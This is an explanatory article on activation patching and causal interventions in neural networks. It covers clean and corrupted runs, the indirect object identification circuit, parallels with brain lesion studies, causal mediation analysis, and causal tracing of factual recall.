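# Activation Patching and Causal Interventions for Localizing Computation in Neural Networks

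## How an activation patching experiment works

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network carry out a given behavior. A researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites part of its internal state with the state saved from a run on another input, and measures how the output changes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls it a primary tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer the computations inside trained networks.

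An activation is any value that the network computes while processing an input, as opposed to its weights, which stay the same across inputs. Researchers can also read activations without changing them, but this shows only that some information is present. Later stages of the network may ignore or overwrite that information. Patching is an interventional technique, a kind that *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes as showing what a model uses, whereas observational techniques show what it represents.

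### The parts of a transformer

Most patching experiments on language models use transformers, which predict the next piece of a text. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in where they split text. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The transformer then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that serves as the starting state at that token's position.

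The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention stage followed by an MLP stage (for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). Neither stage replaces the vector at a position. Each one computes an output and adds it on:

$$x_{\text{after layer}} = x_{\text{before layer}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The residual stream is a running total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It does no processing itself; it carries information between layers. Because each part's contribution is a separate term, an experimenter can swap one without changing the others already in the sum.

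The attention stage moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. At every position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. When the query at one position matches the key at another, the head "attends" to that other position by transforming the value there and adding the result to the stream at the query's position. A head can attend only to its own position and earlier ones. The MLP stage works on each position separately, and its internal units are the neurons. Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all components, meaning that an experimenter can overwrite their outputs.

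After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, regardless of the other logits. If the logit for "Paris" is 3 higher than the logit for "Rome", then "Paris" is about 20 times as probable ($e^3 \approx 20$). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, regard logit differences as a natural unit for transformers because, apart from a final rescaling step, whatever a component adds to the residual stream adds a fixed amount to the logit difference.

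### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate the basic experiment with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome". There are three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt while the experimenter saves the activations of the components of interest.
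2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's output with the output saved in the clean run.

The patched run is identical to the corrupted run up to the chosen component. There, the code replaces the component's Colosseum output with its Eiffel Tower output. Every later layer computes as usual from the altered residual stream, so the measured effect includes the downstream changes the swap causes. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", the inserted activation carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and the rest of the model used it.

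The two prompts are deliberately similar. Both are in English, name a landmark, and call for a place. A component that deals only with these shared properties produces nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it has almost no effect. A component with a null result may therefore still be active, but either it contributes little to the difference between these two prompts or something else compensates for the patch.

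Denoising patches clean activations into a corrupted run. Noising does the reverse, patching corrupted activations into a clean run to see what this disrupts. The two methods can give different results.

### The normalized effect

To put a number on the result, take the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" in each run. Call this logit difference $LD$. The raw change that a patch causes is hard to compare across prompts, since some prompt pairs start further apart than others. Researchers therefore usually divide it by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

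$$\text{normalized effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means that it restored the clean logit difference in full. Suppose that the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. Then the normalized effect is

$$\frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

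In the corrupted run, "Rome" was about 20 times as likely as "Paris", but after the patch "Paris" was about 4.5 times as likely as "Rome".

The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patch that pushes the output further toward "Rome" than the corrupted run scores below 0, and one that exceeds the clean run's logit difference scores above 1. If the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes meaningless. A score of 0.5 is ambiguous in this example because it corresponds to a logit difference of zero, which a patch can produce either by supplying half of the missing information or by damaging the model until it no longer distinguishes between the two cities.

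The scores of separate components need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that a component does three quarters of the computation. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, the saved output of a late component already reflects everything that earlier components did in the clean run. A late component may therefore score high even if it mostly passes on what earlier components computed.

### Sweeps

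Each patch tests one component, so to search a model, researchers repeat the patched run for every component of a given type and plot the scores, typically in a grid with layers along one side. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Testing every head takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair, plus the clean and corrupted runs. Testing every head separately at each position of a 15-token prompt would take 2,160 patched runs.

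One prompt pair is rarely enough, since its quirks could drive the result. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts in one of their sweeps over the heads of GPT-2 small, which took 72,000 patched runs. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect over all heads. This rule identifies outliers without judging a plot by eye, but it is not a test of statistical significance.

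Patching a model this small takes little compute, but patching a large one takes a significant amount. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, identifies the extra forward pass per measurement as the method's drawback. Attribution patching is a common shortcut that estimates a patch's effect by multiplying the difference between a component's clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the metric, which is how fast the metric changes as that activation changes. According to *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a single forward and backward pass yields estimates for all the connections in the model. These estimates assume that the metric changes linearly with the activation, so researchers still have reason to check interesting results by running the real patch.

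### The indirect object identification task

Much of what researchers know about the strengths and weaknesses of patching comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model should complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes such sentences, which they generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary and not just the two names.

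A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure. They called this set of heads and the connections between them a circuit, and found it by working backward from the logits with a more selective form of patching. These are its main classes of head, starting with those that act first:

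- Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where.
- Induction heads, which in general continue repeated patterns (after "A B … A" they raise the logit of "B"), here attend from the second "John" to the token after the first one and provide much the same signal by another route.
- S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject "John", carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the attention of the name mover heads away from "John".
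- Name mover heads attend from the last token to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name mover heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

The circuit also includes previous token heads, which supply the induction heads, and backup heads, which matter mainly when name movers are missing.

The negative heads work against the right answer, which seems counterproductive. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later examined one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), on ordinary text instead of IOI sentences. When earlier layers already predict a token that appears in the context, this head lowers that token's logit, which often prevents a naive repetition. The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's effect to this behavior. The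 IOI sentences had therefore revealed a real component but only a small part of what it does, and any patching result on one narrow task may be incomplete in the same way.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) used a different method to trace the inputs of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. This fits the original account, in which the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend by changing their queries.

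### Exploratory and confirmatory experiments

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory from confirmatory patching experiments, which call for different designs. In an exploratory experiment, researchers search for candidate components, usually by patching one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position before moving on to single heads or neurons. In a confirmatory experiment, researchers test whether a proposed circuit includes everything needed for the task. They patch many components at once, typically everything outside the circuit, and check whether the model's behavior stays the same.

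IOI shows why a sweep alone is not enough. Zhang and Nanda ran one in which the corrupted prompt swapped the second "John" for "Mary", so that the correct answer became "John". Scored by logit difference, it detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers. Every head that it flagged was in the published circuit. But someone who had stopped there would have missed most of the heads that write the answer. (The published circuit is the nearest thing to an answer key here, though it is itself a product of patching and could have gaps of its own.)

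To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all attention heads outside it with average values and left the MLP layers intact. The resulting model achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. A sweep could not have shown this because it never tests the heads together. The result means that the circuit's heads are nearly sufficient for the task when the MLP layers are intact. However, a smaller set might do as well, and the full model may also use heads outside the circuit.

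### Overlapping names

Papers use different names for activation patching and its variants, and not always consistently. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced the term "causal tracing" in 2022 for a version that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. Others have since used it for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term. They use "resample ablation" for the opposite direction, where activations from a corrupted prompt replace those of a clean run.

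The term "interchange intervention" comes from 2020 work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it as running the model on a "base" input while setting chosen internal values to what they would have been for a "source" input. This is the patched run, but the definition doesn't specify which input is the clean one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, uses "activation patching" more broadly, to include replacing values with zeros, averages or random noise. Because usage varies so much, readers can learn little about an experiment from the name of its method. It is safer to check which input the altered run was processing and where the inserted values came from.

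## Origins in brain lesion studies and causal mediation analysis

Long before activation patching, neurologists inferred what brain regions do from the abilities people lost when those regions were injured. Activation patching uses the same logic as these lesion studies and has some of the same problems. Its formulas come from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step.

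### Inferring function from lesions

A lesion is damage to a limited area of tissue. If it impairs one ability but leaves another intact, neuropsychologists call the result a single dissociation. This is weak evidence for a specialized region, because the impaired ability may just be more demanding and so suffer first from any damage. In a double dissociation, a lesion elsewhere impairs the second ability but spares the first. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patterns, so neuropsychologists infer that the two areas work at least partly independently.

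The best-known case in memory research is Henry Molaison, or H.M. A surgeon removed tissue from the medial temporal lobes on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus and the amygdala, to control his epilepsy. The seizures eased, but Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He could still hold information in mind for about 30 seconds, so some part of the removed tissue seemed necessary for forming new long-term memories.

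It took decades to find which damaged brain area impaired object recognition in monkeys, as Bell and Bultitude (2018) recount in *Methods matter*, a review of lesion techniques. Experimenters removed the amygdala, the hippocampus or both by suction. Monkeys that lost one structure had mild trouble recognizing objects, and those that lost both had much more. But the suction had also damaged nearby cortex. Damage to that cortex alone caused similar deficits, whereas a toxin that killed neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala but spared the cortex and passing fibers caused none.

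A lesion in the intended place can still mislead researchers if it also cuts fibers that only pass through the region. Monkeys with suction lesions of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, struggled to relearn which object brought a reward after experimenters reversed the rule. Toxin injections that spared the fibers did not cause this problem, but a small suction lesion aimed at the fibers did. Human cases may need to be reinterpreted for the same reason. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua et al., 2015) compared the lesions of Molaison and two other famous patients with a map of connections from 129 healthy adults. All three lesions overlapped with connections to distant areas, though the map shows where such fibers usually run, not where they ran in these patients.

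A lesion can also disrupt a distant, intact region. In zebra finches, a region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, and both take part in song. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which permanent damage to Nif disrupted the song and the activity in HVC, but both recovered over the next day or two. The song had failed because HVC had suddenly lost its usual input, not because singing requires Nif.

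Recovery can also hide what a damaged region normally does. Monkeys have only brief trouble moving their eyes after permanent damage to either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus, but lasting trouble after damage to both. This suggests that each region can move the eyes by an independent route. Yet when experimenters temporarily silenced the colliculus, stimulating the frontal eye field failed to move the eyes in about half of cases. Apparently, one route could replace the other only after the brain had time to reorganize.

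### The microprocessor experiment

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesion analysis on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

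Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two. Jonas and Kording call it grossly misleading to follow the usual logic and label a transistor that only Donkey Kong requires a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each transistor is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds binary digits, and is not specialized for a game. One game may use that circuit and another may not. The label therefore reveals little about the transistor's job and probably would not hold up if they tested more games.

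The lesions to the chip were perfect, with no collateral damage and no recovery, but each behavior depended on many functions at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers follow this advice to some extent in patching experiments by using closely matched prompts.

### Lesions in artificial networks

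Psychologists were lesioning artificial networks by 1991, when Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged one that they had trained to map the spelling of words to their meanings. According to *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993), the damaged network made both visual and semantic errors, a combination that also occurs in people with deep dyslexia, who may read "river" as "ocean". Engineers, by contrast, prune networks to make them smaller or faster, deleting connections that the networks can do without.

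Such networks also let researchers test the reasoning behind double dissociations. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a 1995 experiment by David Plaut on a network with feed-forward and recurrent connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract words, and damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired performance on concrete words. The network had no separate modules for the two kinds of word, though researchers using the standard reasoning would have inferred them from these results. Concrete words benefited more from the recurrent connections because they had more semantic features. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports that even a network with a single route can produce apparent double dissociations, as extremes of ordinary variation in performance.

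A more recent experiment shows a flaw in removing parts one at a time. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a tiny network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. When they silenced each neuron in turn, two of the input neurons mattered most, and silencing neuron 0 did almost nothing. But when they cut each connection individually, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, even though silencing neuron 0 removes that connection and ten others. Presumably, neuron 0 sends harmful signals without its feedback loop, but sends none when silenced.

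Fakhar and Hilgetag then lesioned many combinations of neurons and calculated each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here it is the average change in score from adding a neuron to a partly lesioned network. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important. The single-lesion ranking reflects the effect of removing each neuron from an otherwise intact network, while the Shapley ranking averages over many damaged networks that never occur in normal play.

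### Total, direct and indirect effects

Lesions can show that a system needs a part, but not which of the part's inputs matter. Causal mediation analysis starts from a specific change in the input and follows its effect through the part. The definitions that researchers apply to neural networks come mainly from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), first published in 2001. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which may have its own effect on the disease. The drug can therefore affect the disease both directly and through aspirin, the mediator.

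Let $x$ stand for treatment and $x^*$ for no treatment. $Y_x$ is a patient's outcome with treatment, and $Z_x$ is the amount of aspirin that the patient takes with treatment. $Y_{x^*, Z_x}$ is the outcome for an untreated patient who receives the amount of aspirin that he or she would have taken with treatment. Averaging over patients (written $E$) gives three effects:

$$\text{total effect} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

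$$\text{natural direct effect} = E[Y_{x, Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

$$\text{natural indirect effect} = E[Y_{x^*, Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

The direct effect is the change in outcome when patients receive the drug but their aspirin intake stays at its untreated level. The indirect effect is the change when they don't receive the drug but take the aspirin it would have led them to take. These effects are hard to measure in medicine because no one can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, but an experimenter can run a neural network on as many versions of an input as they like. If the corrupted prompt corresponds to no treatment, the clean prompt to treatment, and a component to aspirin, then the indirect effect is the result of a denoising patch. The normalized effect is the indirect effect divided by the total effect.

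In linear models, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In general they do not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero, because the drug does nothing without aspirin. Suppose that aspirin alone does nothing either. Then the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. The relation that always holds involves the reverse change, from treatment to no treatment:

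$$\text{total effect}_{x^* \to x} = \text{direct effect}_{x^* \to x} - \text{indirect effect}_{x \to x^*}$$

If a cure counts as 1, keeping the drug but removing the aspirin changes the outcome by −1, so the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. A component in this position would show no effect under denoising and the full effect under noising.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, used these definitions to study gender bias, mainly in GPT-2. Given a prompt such as "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it:

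$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})}$$

In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so $y \approx 0.14$. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and $y$ rose to about 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes, which makes the total effect

$$\frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

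To find a neuron's indirect effect, they ran the "nurse" prompt with that neuron set to its value from the "man" prompt. To find its direct effect, they ran the "man" prompt with the neuron held at its "nurse" value. They repeated this for 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. To study attention heads, they used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. They patched the attention weights, which determine where a head attends, instead of the head's output.

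In GPT-2 small, patching 10 well-chosen heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and patching 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching every neuron. Many of the other heads reduced the effect, so the result for all 144 includes contributions that cancel out.

Neurons had far larger effects together than separately, which Vig and colleagues call synergy. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, but patching them all at once had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues found their results robust to other metrics, but measuring effects as ratios can be enough to produce such a gap. If two neurons each triple $y$ by adding a fixed amount to the logit difference, each has an effect of 2 alone, but their joint effect is 8.

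In every GPT-2 model, the summed effects of individual attention heads came within about 11% of their joint effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. Vig and colleagues infer that the heads work mostly independently. But the total effect on these sentences was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and compounding changes that small gives a similar result to adding them.

### Interchange interventions

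Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component. Interchange interventions test a more specific claim, that an internal value plays a particular role in an algorithm the researcher wrote down in advance. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) studied a version of Google's BERT language model that decides whether one sentence entails another. "Dance" entails "move", but negation reverses the direction, so "not move" entails "not dance". A simple algorithm for this task stores the relation between the two words that differ, reverses it if the sentences contain "not", and outputs the result.

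If BERT stores this word relation in some vector, then copying the vector from one example into another should flip the answer exactly when the two examples have different relations. Geiger et al. tested this at one promising location by swapping vectors between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps in total. They found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap had the predicted result. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$. Chance therefore does not explain the result, but the largest subset covers less than 4% of the data, though the search could have missed larger ones.

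Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed this into a general method and illustrated it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third. To test this, they run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the vector that supposedly holds the first sum with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The correct sums for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so this prediction is much more specific than a claim that the location matters.

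In symbols, let $C$ be the algorithm with a variable $S$, and let $N$ be the network with a location $L$. For all inputs $a$ and $a'$, the test requires

$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

where the arrow means that $S$ or $L$ takes the value it has on input $a'$. If this holds for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler model whose variables respond to interventions as the matching parts of the network do.

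On a harder entailment task, a BERT-based model reached 88% accuracy and an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46%. Geiger and colleagues tested parts of an algorithm for the task on 1,000 examples and looked for the largest subset in which all swaps agreed with the algorithm. These subsets were much larger for BERT than for the LSTM. The researchers also trained probes, classifiers that try to read information from activations. One variable, the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences, could be read with probes at nearly every location examined in BERT, but swaps showed that the model used it at only a few.

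### From 2020 to current use

- **2020:** Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced interchange interventions.
- **2021:** *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* turned the test into a training method, which rewards a network for responding to swaps as a chosen algorithm would.
- **2022:** Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to study how models recall facts, and Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit.
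- **2023:** *Causal Abstraction* extended the theory to variables that a network spreads across many neurons. Zhang and Nanda compared ways of designing patching experiments.
- **2024:** *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) applied mediation analysis to gender bias in GLIP, a model that processes images and text. The interventions included masking the pixels that show a person and replacing "man" or "woman" with "person".
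- **2025:** *CAuSE* (2025) used interchange interventions in a method for explaining classifiers in plain language. It reverses the usual labels, so that the inserted value comes from the "base" input and not from the "source".
- **2026:** Vaidvanathan and colleagues kept Pearl's vocabulary in the title of *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

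## Causal tracing of facts with noised subject embeddings

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where in the network such answers come from, using the mediation analysis that Vig and colleagues had applied to gender bias. Their method, causal tracing, became a common way to localize facts, and researchers are still testing the account of factual recall that Meng and colleagues drew from it.

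### The procedure

Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Each prompt names a subject (the Space Needle) and a relation (its location), and the model has to supply the object (Seattle). Their method is a form of denoising that uses noise instead of a second prompt to create the corrupted run. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens and left the other tokens unchanged. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. They then repeated the run with the same noise but restored the state from the clean run at one token position and one layer. The state's indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer.

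Adding noise avoids the need to find a matching landmark, but it also gives the model embeddings unlike those of any real word. Because each draw of noise is different, Meng and colleagues used ten draws per prompt. The noise also has to be strong, because with a third as much, the answer's probability hardly fell and there was little to restore.

### The early and late sites

The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run. Meng and colleagues report this gap, the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at either of two sites recovered much of the gap.

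The late site is at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers. It is expected to matter, because the model computes its prediction from the last state at that position. The new finding was the early site, at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring one clean state raised the answer's probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the total effect. In the Space Needle prompt, the state at "Needle" cannot depend on the words "is in downtown", because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The model must therefore compute whatever that state contributes without any information from those words that the prompt is about location.

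To find out whether MLPs or attention were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored only the outputs of one or the other. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 points for attention, but these ten-layer results do not identify any single MLP as responsible. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Two larger models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, gave similar traces, except that attention in the first few layers had a more visible effect.

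### The severed-MLP test

A clean state at the early site might already contain what later tokens need, or it might only identify the subject, leaving MLPs in higher layers to look up the rest. Restoring states cannot distinguish these cases, since the MLPs above always process the restored state.

Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, restoring a clean state at the last subject token but holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. The restored state could then affect the answer only through paths that bypassed those MLP computations.

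With the MLPs severed, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLPs in between change the subject's representation in a way the answer requires, and that they have done so by the higher layers. This result is better evidence than the 6.6 points alone because it concerns what the MLPs compute from a clean input, not just what their saved outputs contain.

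Severing attention produced no such pattern, which Meng and colleagues took as further evidence that MLPs play a special role. This half of the test is weak because attention at the last subject token can read only that token and earlier ones, and any earlier subject tokens are still noised. Attention would therefore have had little clean information to add even if it had not been severed.

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found a related problem with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Restoring early attention outputs at the last subject token had a large effect, but severing the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated reduced that effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layers. When they instead set the attention outputs to zero over five consecutive early layers, the model produced far fewer words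 associated with the subject. Severing can therefore miss a contribution from attention that other interventions reveal.

### From recall to storage

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, middle-layer MLPs receive a representation of the subject at its last token and output properties the model has memorized about it. These outputs accumulate over several layers, and attention in higher layers copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

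The traces support only part of this. They show that when the subject is noised, restoring clean activations at the early site can partly restore the answer, and that MLPs contribute much of this effect. They don't show that the MLPs store the fact, because storage is a claim about weights and causal tracing changes only activations. The same traces could arise if the MLPs did some other necessary job, such as recognizing that "Space" and "Needle" form one name, while weights elsewhere supplied "Seattle". Meng and colleagues had separate evidence for storage, from editing MLP weights to change facts, but researchers dispute whether a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored.

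Causal tracing can also miss stored facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the method relies almost wholly on what the model uses. A fact that the model does not use on a given prompt would therefore not appear in the trace.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained the small model Pythia-410M on invented facts of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then gave the right capital 99.5% of the time after "The capital of X is" but never after "- Capital of X:". Patching the state just before the answer from the first kind of prompt into the second raised accuracy on the second from 0% to 96.3%. Patching the state at the country's name had no effect. Adding a single direction derived from facts about birth years worked almost as well (91.0%), so the patch was not merely copying the answer.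 The model had learned the capitals but could not retrieve them from the second wording.

### Minimal paths through the layers

Several layers may build up the subject's representation. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied which of these layers a given fact needs. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model answers correctly. They patched whole states at the subject's tokens and used no random noise.

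The first operation, "lock", copies the subject's state after a given layer into all higher layers, so the model stops updating it. The aim is to find the earliest layer at which the model still gives the right answer, which is layer 9 for "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

The second operation, "isolate", tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough to process the subject's name. The first chosen layer receives the subject's original embedding, and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The layers in between receive states from a run on a different subject, here Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still outputs "German", the skipped layers were not necessary for processing Merkel's name.

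A greedy search then builds the path by making the longest jump that works at each step:

1. Sending the embedding straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so this jump is too long.
2. Sending it to layer 4 preserves "German", which makes layer 4 the first step.
3. From layer 4, the longest jump that works is to layer 8.
4. Layer 9 completes the path.

So for this fact, only layers 4, 8 and 9 need to process the subject. To look for a second path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring it to finish by the layer that locking had identified.

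| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which locking first works | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average length of first path, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of second path, counting the embedding | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

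Two thirds of the first paths in LLaMA are contiguous, so the word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title fits Qwen much better. Redundancy is common in both models. In about a third of prompts, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. A greedy search can miss paths, so there are probably more alternatives than they found.

The second paths work when an experimenter forces the model to take them, but Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether the model uses them in ordinary use. The depth of these paths depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the latest state from the path instead of states from another subject, path lengths barely changed, but the second paths ended three or four layers later on average.

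Another of their experiments is evidence against retrieval happening at a single moment. They inserted the finished state from the end of the first path into all later layers, but gave the earlier layers states from the other subject. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In these cases, the rest of the network apparently also depended on earlier versions of the subject's representation.

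Hochman and colleagues conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is simplistic and misleading. This describes the 2022 hypothesis a little unfairly, since Meng and colleagues already proposed that information accumulates across layers, and they needed to patch ten layers at a time to see an effect. The new evidence counts more strongly against the idea that each fact has one location. It does not separate the contributions of MLPs and attention, because every layer on a path includes both, and it does not test the role of the last subject token, because the patches cover the whole name.

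### What survives of the 2022 account

The early site is the result best supported by later work. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, swapped states between prompts such as "The capital of France is" and the same prompt about Japan in four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. In early and middle layers, swapping the state at the country's name changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while swapping the state at the final token did so in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed. Success in the earliest layers is almost guaranteed, since swapping the state there amounts to changing the input word. How long the effect lasts is more informative. In Llama-3-8B, the reversal came at about layers 20 to 22, long after the layer at which locking works in the closely related LLaMA 3.1 8B. The subject's representation often seems to be ready well before the model uses it at the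 end of the prompt.

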